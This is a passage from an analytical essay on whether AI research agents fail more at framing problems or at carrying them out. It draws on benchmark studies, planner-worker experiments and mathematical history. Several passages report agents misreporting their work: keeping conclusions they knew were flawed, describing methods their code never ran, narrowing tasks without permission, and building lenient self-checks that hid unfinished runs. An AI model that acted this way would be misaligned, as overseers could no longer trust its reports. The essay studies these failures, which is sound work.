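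The researchers all expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about the pace. Owen described one task to them, replacing a component of a model with a cheaper variant and testing the result. One researcher thought an AI able to do this would automate 60 percent of their work, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight doubted that AI would manage such tasks soon. They were too cautious. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026, AI systems had become increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies.

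They were right about the order, however, and their reasons bear on the planner's job. They named open-ended planning and novelty among the things AI still lacked. One gave the example of telling an agent to raise a model's score from 75 to 80 percent and leaving it to work out how. Another raised a problem with integration. If an agent tries a new design and reports failure, the researcher may not know whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake.

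Tasks that are hard to automate are not necessarily hard for people. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers long before they could recognise a cat. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which jobs would stay with human planners for a while than of which parts of research are hard.

### Two cases from alignment research

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that strong alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He observes that each new person able to lead research starts in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programmes do little to advance each other, and adding John Wentworth doesn't much speed up either. Support staff and an occasional like-minded colleague might double a leader's pace, but Soares has tried several ways of getting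 leaders to work in the same direction, and none worked.

Soares attributes this to the size of the space of possible approaches. Most people can't make progress in it without an intuition to guide them, and the few who have an intuition tend to have different ones. In a deliberately crude model, every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so a hundred leaders would take as long as one.

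Soares concedes that real paths differ in length, which means that adding researchers can still save a lot of time. Suppose each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher then needs 30 years on average. If four researchers follow separate paths, the first to finish needs 18 years on average, and with nine researchers the average falls to 14. The gain would be much larger if their work stacked perfectly, since four researchers would then need only seven and a half years.

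Soares's observation also follows partly from whom he counts as a visionary. Someone who starts a new research programme looks like one, while someone who joins an existing programme and speeds it up looks like a supporter. In a young field with few agreed standards, little forces the visionaries to converge. One reader replied that new fields commonly take 30 or 40 years before people can build smoothly on each other's work.

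If Soares is right, the ability to frame alignment problems is scarce and hard to combine across researchers, which supports premise 1. It is less clear whether this applies to AI. Instances of one model share their training and probably most of their intuitions, so their work might combine better than people's does. For the same reason, a thousand instances might explore few ideas that a single instance would not.

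The other case is Scott Garrabrant's search for logical induction, where the early systems helped but did not become parts of the final method. The requirements for a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements are fairly easy to list. For example, it should give each possible value of a distant, uncomputed digit of pi a probability of one in ten, and it should not stay confident in two contradictory statements. Garrabrant worked towards systems that met more and more of these requirements at once.

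The final method, which Garrabrant published with four colleagues in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical statements. Its main requirement is that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Many desirable properties follow from that one requirement.

Short-lived workers could have done much of the early work, because "find a system with this property" is a task someone can write down and check. But the market condition was not on the list, so finding it would have been left to whoever looked at all the results together. This supports the view that the hard part was framing and integration. However, this is one case, known here from a colleague's informal account, and it doesn't show whether Garrabrant had to build the earlier systems personally or could have learned as much from good notes about them.

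### Problems that waited centuries

Mathematics has many problems that were easy for people in the field to state but that nobody could solve. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the question, and after it had been famous for a century or so, choosing to work on it took no special taste. If most of the difficulty of research lay in finding the question, problems like this should have been nearly solved once someone had asked them. AI has also recently solved some long-standing problems, which the next section discusses.

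Defenders of premise 1 can reply that stating a question is only the beginning of framing it. On this view, mathematicians still lacked an intermediate frame that would turn the famous question into one they had the means to answer. Three well-known cases fit this view quite well.

| Problem | Stated | Intermediate frame | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 1637 | 1986: Ken Ribet, following an idea of Gerhard Frey, proves that it follows from a conjecture about elliptic curves | 1994: Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor |
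| Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres | 1611 | 1953: László Fejes Tóth reduces it to a finite but enormous calculation | 1998: Thomas Hales, with Samuel Ferguson |
| Poincaré conjecture on three-dimensional shapes | 1904 | 1982: Richard Hamilton introduces an equation that gradually smooths a shape out | 2002–2003: Grigori Perelman |

Mathematicians took about 350 years to find the intermediate frame for Fermat's problem and another eight to find the proof. For the other two problems, the frame also took much longer to find than the proof that followed.

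The dates make the reply look stronger than it is, because mathematicians did not spend all those years looking for a frame. In 1700 nobody could have connected Fermat's equation to the conjecture that Wiles proved, since the theory behind the conjecture didn't exist yet. Other people built that theory over the following centuries, mostly for other purposes. Historians also identify the decisive frame once the proof is known, and pay less attention to promising frames that led nowhere.

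Much of the difficulty also remained once the frame was in place. From 1986, number theorists knew what result would suffice to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most thought that result was out of reach. The task could now be written down beforehand, so by that test only execution remained. Wiles did have to find further frames along the way, but if every new idea inside a proof counts as framing, premise 1 means only that hard problems need ideas.

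Kepler's conjecture is the most troublesome case for premise 1. After 1953, a proof still required computers and an immense amount of checking, and Hales's proof involved solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. But Hales first had to find a way of dividing up space that kept the calculation feasible, so part of the remaining difficulty was in the decomposition.

The reply therefore only partly succeeds. It explains why problems that stayed open for centuries don't refute premise 1, but it gives no reason to think that framing was most of the difficulty in solving them. It also concedes part of the premise, because someone has already chosen the question in a famous open problem. Alignment research has few questions as exact as Fermat's. Garrabrant's list of desirable properties came fairly close, but the single condition that tied the properties together was found only with the solution.

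## Where do AI research agents succeed and fail?

Experiments with AI research agents come closer than the art-school study to separating the difficulty of framing a problem from the difficulty of carrying out the work. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it use tools, write files and run code. Experimenters can choose how fully to frame a problem before giving it to the agent, then read a log of everything the agent did.

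### Giving an agent the question without the experiment

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published studies of how language models behave. It represents each study as a tree. The root is the study's broadest question, such as whether language models have social biases. The branches narrow that question, for instance to whether a model shows racial bias when it writes medical reports. Each leaf is a fully specified experiment with a dataset, a method and a measure of success.

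Each agent gets the leaf's parent, the question one level up, together with the data and the measure of success. An agent given the leaf itself would only have to follow instructions, while one given the root might do good research on a different part of the topic, which nobody could score against the paper. Someone else has chosen the question and begun the framing, but the agent still has to design the experiment, run it and say what the results mean.

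A language model scores an agent by breaking its conclusion and the published one into single claims and comparing them. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that are right with the share of the published claims that the agent found. If an agent makes four claims and two are right, covering two of the paper's five, it scores 44 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested four agents on 30 studies, mostly in August 2025. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7, but its results were erratic. On one task, its three attempts averaged 66.7 with so wide a spread that two must have scored 100 and the third 0.

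Agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment. For the study "Lost in the Middle", they had to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. This question specifies what to vary and what to measure, so an agent can move the relevant document from first place to last and record the accuracy at each position. Accuracy is highest at the two ends. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, scored 91.7.

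Another task was to find out whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. A patient's notes may reveal race in several places, so the original researchers removed every such clue and then added back a single label. Two versions of a case then differed only in that label. According to Wang and colleagues, no agent built this control. The agents ran the more obvious experiment, which is misleading because they added labels to notes that still contained other clues. Two of the four agents scored zero on all three attempts, and the best averaged 34.2.

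An appendix to the paper casts some doubt on this. It prints one agent's report on the racial-bias task, and in it the agent claims to have removed all cues to race before adding the labels. That agent found no significant difference between groups. Either its description of its own work was false, or at least one agent did build the control and lost marks for reaching a different answer. (The answer was weak in any case, since the agent got usable responses to only 182 of its 500 prompts.)

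On the project's website, Wang and colleagues attribute 73.6 percent of errors to planning, 17.8 percent to analysis, 5.6 percent to execution and 3.0 percent to writing the code. The counting method favours planning, so these figures support premise 1 less strongly than they appear to. A language model assigned each error to the stage where it first arose, and Wang and colleagues then reviewed its choices. Under the model's instructions, any departure from the original researchers' method counted as a planning error. A coding mistake in an experiment that departed from that method might therefore never appear in the totals.

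The difficulty ratings are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them without regard to how the agents did. They rated each task on how much reframing or multi-stage design it needed, how easily a naive comparison would mislead, and how complex the analysis was. Based on the published scores for each task, Claude Code averaged about 68 on the seven easy tasks, 52 on the 12 medium ones and 28 on the 11 hard ones. None of the three ratings measures the amount of engineering, but an elaborate design usually needs more code too.

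Wang and colleagues also designed the main set of tasks to need little engineering. They left out studies that required training large models, and most runs finished within an hour. When they added ten tasks from computer vision and the study of neural networks, setting up datasets became an obstacle. On the tasks that needed more computation, the main failures moved from planning to implementation and execution. The share of errors that come from planning therefore depends partly on how much engineering work the experimenters leave in the tasks.

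### Six days on an unpublished question

An agent that works for an hour has little time to reconsider its approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) allowed much more time. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, then asked some of the original authors to review the results as if they were conference submissions. One question was about the "personas" that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

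Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for renting GPUs. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

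The first ideas were also good, and the reviewers found them reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the personas agent, which had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, settled on the first after five hours because a quick test looked promising. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It spent the more than 100 hours it had left arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

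The two agents could send drafts to a separate instance that saw only the paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

In the terms used here, this is a failure of integration. The agents began with sensible hypotheses but could not revise them well when the results were disappointing. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

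The initial framing was questionable too, though. Some of the reviewers' most serious criticisms were about the data, such as a set of personality traits that the agent seemed to have picked by hand. Even a good hypothesis can be paired with an experiment that can't show whether it is true, as also happened in the racial-bias task. The agents were weak at deciding what would count as evidence, and this did the most damage when they had to decide whether the idea had failed or only the test.

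Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This agent also produced a paper with no novel contribution, but unlike the earlier agent, it spent most of its $3,000 moving between hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it finally chose. The money ran out in just over two days. The agent did at least find a real dataset.

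The software bug offers a little evidence about how losing memory affects the agents. It forced the detector agent to restart from its project files 14 times and the personas agent five times, and each restart erased what the agent had built up in its working context. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or in how the two agents failed. Two runs on different questions prove very little, and the agent with more restarts did get the lower score. Still, the personas agent kept its context for most of the project and made the same kinds of mistake.

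Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which probably encouraged the long defence of a negative result. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the drafts, so the low scores are unlikely to come only from human prejudice.

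### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problems on a larger scale. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven sciences and ran each task with eight combinations of model and software. An AI judge read the code, data, logs and final report from each of the 800 runs and marked which of 45 kinds of failure the run contained. It found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. Only 7.9 percent were engineering faults such as crashes and numerical errors.

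In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5 percent of the runs, the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work but still reported its original conclusion.

In one task, for example, an agent had to find out whether a simple model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems as well as a neural network. The agent reported that its simple model beat the network by 22.4 percent. But the network had learned so little that it explained less than 8 percent of the variation in demand, whereas the agent itself noted that more than 60 percent was typical. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its review, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent.

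The agent here had the insight to see the problem and the skill to fix it, and retraining the network would have taken very little work. Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. A planner could just as well give the repair to a new worker. In 72.1 percent of runs, the report described a method that the code did not carry out. A short-lived instance could check for this by comparing the two. Failures like these ruin research, but they are not evidence that framing is hard.

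Such checks would not help when an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, because nothing in its files shows that one is missing. Fei and colleagues class this as a failure to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, a category that also includes shallow literature searches and makes up roughly 7 percent of all instances. The true share may be higher, because missing hypotheses are hard to count.

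The percentages also depend on how the researchers divided failures into categories. Seven of the 45 categories concern engineering, so engineering would account for about 16 percent of failures if every category were equally common. The actual figure, 7.9 percent, is about half that, which still suggests that engineering was a relative strength, but a smaller one than 7.9 percent alone implies. The counts don't show which failures ruined a result and which were minor.

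Agents also ignore evidence in tasks much narrower than a whole research project. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, researchers gave agents chemistry problems such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of 619 tasks. Both planners and workers with a single bounded task can make this mistake.

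### When a scientist supplies the frame

If framing is most of the difficulty, agents should do far better once an expert has done it for them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each would have to meet. The agents received these conditions and the original paper, code and data, and had no time limit.

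Nine agents wrote 135 papers in total, and none met every condition. Lee and colleagues also checked the papers' integrity, and 114 failed, usually because the paper did not match its code, its numbers contradicted the records, or it reported work the agent had never done.

The score of zero understates how well the agents did, because a single unmet item failed a paper. For example, 128 papers lacked a required file or record, such as a plan written before the experiments began. On the scientific targets, 83 papers fell short and 52 did not. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting at least 90 percent of the items on the scientist's success conditions in four of its 15 papers. The same model also judged the papers, which is a reason to be careful about its lead.

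Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to see what had gone wrong. In 21 of them, the agent narrowed the task without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. In 34, it recognised that it was not meeting a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of fixing it. Lenient self-checking was more common, with 58 cases.

In one case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then built a checking program from the same script, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned runs had never started. An instance that compared the results with the original plan could have found the gap quickly.

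Running for longer did not lead to better papers. DeepSeek's model ran for a median of 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2.9 hours, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's papers were much better. Lee and colleagues also found no clear relation between running time and quality among papers by the same agent. Harder problems may take longer, which could hide a benefit of longer runs, but long runs plainly did not make up for poor checking.

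These results are evidence against the idea that framing is most of the difficulty. A scientist had chosen each question and defined success, and the agents still failed, often at the tedious work of doing everything they had promised and reporting it accurately. The evidence is not conclusive, because about half of the proposals left the agent to decide which experiment would answer the question. That decision is also part of framing, and agents struggled with it in the racial-bias task.

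### Problems that come with a score

Outcome-gradable problems are those on which an automatic measure can score any proposed solution. They are a useful comparison because an agent cannot explain away a bad score with caveats. Kirgis and colleagues list several on which agents have beaten human experts, including training small language models efficiently and an Anthropic project on training stronger models under the supervision of weaker ones.

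The winning methods mostly combine known ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had noticed in earlier experiments that agents struggled to come up with new ideas, and suspected that they were focusing too much on code other people had already submitted. It therefore ran newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

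OpenAI and Anthropic give more favourable accounts of their own models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, on its own from a fairly underspecified prompt. (Post-training turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant.) According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said that this saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page technical document on the models does not mention it.

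This does not contradict Prime Intellect's result, because post-training a model may only mean adapting methods that OpenAI's researchers already use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That small share does not seriously weaken premise 1 if the decisions people make matter more than the rest. For example, a person who makes one decision in 20 may be choosing the project, while the other 19 concern the order in which to run the tests.

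### The mathematical exception

AI has solved some long-standing open problems in mathematics, which goes well beyond incremental work. People posed these problems, but solving one can require finding an intermediate frame, as it did with Fermat's Last Theorem. Where the AI solutions required one, they are evidence that AI can reframe a problem.

These successes contrast with the agent that gave up on six approaches in 14 hours. The most likely explanation is that failure can be recognised reliably in mathematics, because a gap makes a proof invalid and a computer can often find the gap. An agent can therefore abandon a bad approach with confidence, or keep working on a promising one.

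A disappointing experiment is harder to interpret because the idea may be wrong, the test may have been too small, or the code may contain an error. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 had worried about this ambiguity, which no program can resolve automatically. If this explanation is right, AI systems can produce new frames but are poor at judging them without an external check. None of the studies tests the explanation directly, which would require giving the same agents matched problems with and without a reliable check.

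An AI company can spend far more on a famous problem than the $3,000 of credit that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each question, and this difference in effort could instead explain the results. But more money alone would probably not have helped the agents running Claude Opus 4.8, because they left most of their credit unspent.

The mathematical record is also selective, since solved problems get more attention than failed attempts. Alignment research has less theory to draw on than mathematics and few results that a computer can verify, so it looks more like the experimental projects on which agents failed than like number theory.

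### Which acts are hard, and for which models?

None of these studies tests whether AI can choose a good question. People supplied the questions because the results couldn't be scored without them. Anthropic's figure for decisions about direction may be relevant, but nobody outside the company can tell what those decisions were.

By the middle of 2026, neither producing first hypotheses nor most engineering seemed to be a bottleneck, at least for Claude Opus 4.8 on two machine learning questions. Agents still struggled to design experiments that could settle an empirical question, judge the results and change course. The evidence on experimental design comes partly from the agents of August 2025, which are now several generations old. The evidence on judging results and changing course is more recent, covering Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 and a wider range of models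 in October.

The later models are improving quickly at the parts that Lee and colleagues could measure:

| Model | Average share of the scientist's requirements met | Papers passing every integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 11 of 15 |

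Inaccurate reporting was nearly universal among the weaker models but affected only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, so it may not be a permanent feature of AI research. Backtracking may be improving too, but the audit of 64 logs can't show this because the newest models may be missing from it. Lee and colleagues say the sample covers all nine agents, but they drew it from 105 papers, which is the output of seven.

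The evidence supports a narrower claim than premise 1 of the objection. Much of the difficulty that AI agents have with experimental research lies in integration and in deciding what would count as evidence. Much of the rest is carelessness, which short-lived checkers could reduce. Even the narrower claim is not fully supported, because in all these studies the agent that planned the work was also responsible for carrying it out, which makes it hard to tell whether the planning or the execution failed. For example, when the detector agent dropped a hypothesis after a small test on artificial data, a better planner might have ordered a larger test, or a better worker might have reported that the small one was inconclusive.

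## When planner and workers are separate models, which one needs the ability?

Researchers can separate planning from execution by giving them to different models and varying the ability of each. A strong planner with weak workers sometimes beats a weak planner with strong workers, as premise 1 predicts, but in several experiments the workers' ability mattered as much as the planner's or more.

### Teaching a small model to split

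An early test went against premise 1. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used two models that are now very old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Vicuna-13B. One model broke a question into at most three sub-questions, and then the same model or the other one answered them. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored 65.1 percent when it did both jobs. The score fell only to 62.9 percent when Vicuna split the questions and GPT-3.5 answered them, but it fell to 28.1 percent when they swapped jobs.

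Wu and colleagues then trained Vicuna to imitate GPT-3.5 at each job. The trained Vicuna scored 67.0 percent as a splitter, slightly better than GPT-3.5, but only 49.0 percent as a solver. Splitting also carried over better to other kinds of question. A splitter trained on reading comprehension still scored 63.2 percent on the maths problems when GPT-3.5 did the solving, while a solver with the same training scored 11.3 percent.

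One of the paper's examples shows why splitting was so easy. The question "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" splits into how old each of them is and which age is greater. Anyone can split it this way without knowing either age, but the solver has to know both. In one of the three test sets, the makers had created each question by joining two simpler ones, so every question had a split built in.

Wu and colleagues suspect that splitting problems is easy to teach but hard to work out unaided, much as a law of physics is easier to learn in class than to discover. If so, a laboratory might need a strong planner only to produce examples for each kind of problem, and a small model could then learn from them and do the splitting. This helps less with research, where the problem may be of a kind that nobody has split before.

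### Lemmas from one model, proofs from another

Splitting a mathematical proof takes more than reading the question, because the planner has to find useful lemmas. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave this job to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size.) DeepSeek-V3 outlined each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The outline stated the lemmas but left their proofs blank, and a model with only 7 billion parameters filled them in.

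The two models proved 220 of 244 problems, many from mathematics competitions. Ren and colleagues later gave the remaining 24 to a specialised prover with 671 billion parameters, which made up to 8,192 attempts at each and proved only two more. The lemmas clearly helped, since the small model could prove hundreds of the training problems in pieces but not whole.

The small model was a specialist in Lean proofs, which general-purpose models of the time struggled to write in full. Each model therefore had an ability the other lacked, so this was not simply a strong planner with weak workers. Nobody tried the reverse, with a weak model writing lemmas for a strong prover. The planner also didn't have to combine the results, because the whole proof is valid once every blank has a valid proof.

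Ren and colleagues then trained single models to do both jobs. On a separate set of 244 problems, the large model proved 88.9 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter version that had learned from it proved 82.0 percent. Here too, a small model could learn much of a large one's ability to split problems.

### A million moves without a mistake

Workers with very limited ability can succeed if someone splits the task perfectly for them. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models of 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out all the moves in one go.

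Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate instance, which saw only what it needed for that move. Several instances answered the same question until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the wrong answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*).

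Suppose each instance is right 99 percent of the time. Without voting, a mistake will probably occur within the first hundred moves. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, so a full run would still contain about one mistake on average. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and a full run has a 99 percent chance of containing no mistakes.

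The system made every move without an error, and fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough. This is close to the ideal case for short-lived workers. Their short lives even helped, because models become less reliable as the text they must track grows.

But the system had no AI planner. The researchers decided in advance that each step would be a single move, and they say that finding good splits automatically is an open question. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. In the racial-bias study, where agents tended to choose the same misleading experiment, a vote would probably have chosen it too.

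### Swapping planners and workers

Anthropic's research system, described in June 2025, is a well-known example of a strong planner with weaker workers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's main result, that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. This compares a team with a single agent, so it is weak evidence about which member of the team needed the ability. The advantage was greatest on questions that require several searches in different directions at once, such as finding the board members of many companies. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, the number of tokens (word fragments) the system used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading more.

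In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the planner and workers separately on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. With the smallest workers, an 8-billion-parameter planner scored 7.9 percent when it acted immediately and 23.0 percent when it reasoned first. Once the planner reasoned, making the workers almost 20 times larger raised the score only to 23.6 percent. Żywot and colleagues concluded that such systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited".

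However, reasoning also reduced the planner's average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. The planner probably worked out more of each answer itself, so the quality of the workers mattered less partly because they had less to do. A larger planner did not clearly help. With reasoning on throughout, a 32-billion-parameter planner scored between 21.2 and 23.6, depending on its workers.

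*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that could not do the work themselves. Each planner saw only part of the task and could not use tools or answer on its own. Ten planners chose workers from the same pool of models, for tasks that included collecting facts from the web and diagnosing faults in computer systems. Average scores ranged from 25.2 with the weakest planner to 50.5 with GPT-5.4, while the models in the pool scored between 17.9 and 24.4 on their own.

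So the planner's ability made a large difference even when the planner could only direct other models. A language model also rated how well each planner split the task, assigned the pieces and combined the results. Combining the results got the lowest ratings, particularly with weaker planners, which fits the trouble research agents have with integration. But Gao and colleagues kept the pool of workers the same, so we can't tell from their experiment whether better workers would have helped as much.

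Better planners and better workers brought similar gains in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026), which varied the planner and the workers on 36 desktop tasks, such as changing a program's settings or filling in a spreadsheet. A worker with 4 billion parameters solved 9 tasks alone. Workers of this size solved 12 with the weakest planner and 21 with the best, Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.6 as the planner, the smallest workers solved 16 and the best solved 24.

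Nearly all of the planner's contribution came from revising the plan. When Opus 4.6 split a task once and could not revise the split, the workers solved ten tasks, only one more than a worker with no planner. When it could revise the split up to ten times, they solved 21. Some revisions only called for another attempt, so part of the gain came from extra tries rather than better judgement.

Koh and colleagues also ran larger tests with 27-billion-parameter workers. On 200 long web tasks, one worker model alone completed 8.5 percent. The same model directing several copies of itself completed 32.0 percent, and Opus 4.6 directing the same workers completed 34.0 percent. Most of the gain came from adding a planner rather than from using a more capable one. Many of these tasks consist of separate searches, such as looking up hotels and flights for a trip, so it is fairly obvious how to split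 them. On another set of web tasks, the corresponding figures were 20.8, 23.8 and 29.5 percent, so most of the gain there came from the better planner.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that ability matters more in the workers than in the planner. On questions whose answers are spread across many web pages, strong workers with a weak planner beat weak workers with a strong planner, whether the models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. With Anthropic's models, strong workers with a weak planner scored 42 percent, while strong models in both roles scored 32 percent. The most likely explanation is that the workers do the reading, and the planner can't use a clue they miss. But this was a small side experiment, and with OpenAI's and Google's models, strong models in both roles did best.

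The three experiments with separate figures for each role give quite different pictures:

| Experiment | Better planner, same workers | Better workers, same planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, school maths | 62.9 → 65.1% | 28.1 → 65.1% |
| Żywot and colleagues, questions that need tools | 7.9 → 23.0% | 23.0 → 23.6% |
| Koh and colleagues, desktop tasks | 33.3 → 58.3% | 44.4 → 66.7% |

Only Wu and colleagues swapped the same two models in both roles, so the two improvements are directly comparable only in the first row. For Żywot and colleagues, the better planner is the same model with reasoning switched on.

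Other experiments give some support to the idea that the planner needs the ability more. *OptAgent* (2026) tried 25 combinations of planner and worker sizes on building-operation tasks and found that accuracy depended mainly on the planner. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested every pairing of three models on web tasks, and pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles. That suggests planning and execution draw on partly different abilities, so the best model for one may not be the best for the other.

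### Training only the planner

A planner may have most of the ability simply because its developers trained only the planner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best-documented commercial example of a trained planner. K2.5 can direct up to 100 workers through 1,500 steps. Moonshot trained the planner by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. Training did not change the workers, which were copies of an earlier version of the model.

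Keeping the workers fixed avoids having to work out which model caused a wrong answer. The planner may have asked the wrong questions, or one of 20 workers may have made a mistake. In the second case, training every model on the team's result would also penalize the 19 workers that did their jobs well. Moonshot instead treats the workers' output as part of the planner's environment, like the results of a web search.

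Moonshot also had to stop the planner from creating workers needlessly. Moonshot counts the planner's steps plus, in each round, those of the slowest worker. If ten workers start together and nine take five steps while one takes 50, the round counts as 50. The planner therefore gains nothing by handing out nine trivial tasks and does better by dividing the long one.

This kind of training optimizes only the planner for success at the whole task. The planner has to learn which tasks to set, how to word them and how much to trust the answers. If workers answer yes-or-no questions and are wrong one time in five, a planner that puts the same question to three workers and takes the majority answer will be wrong only about one time in ten, even though no worker has improved, provided their mistakes are independent.

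When only the planner is trained, a strong planner is weak evidence that planning was the hard part, because every improvement had to come through the planner. The fixed workers get no reward for what happens after they return their results, although they keep whatever goals their earlier training gave them. This difference between the planner and the workers matters for whether the planner becomes dangerous.

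Developers can also train other parts of the system. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys systems in which a small model learns to search, plan or manage memory for a larger model that never changes. For *Sage-A1.5* (2026), the developers recorded complete runs and used the work of both the planner and each worker as training examples. If they score a worker's example by whether the whole task succeeded, the workers are also trained, in part, to help the whole task succeed.

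### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most striking result from a large team of agents is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's account of how its agents proved that this can happen.

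People did much of the planning. OpenAI's researchers started the project on September 1, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

The researchers also gave the agents an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents from the others and showed them the solution to the easier one. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received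 this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

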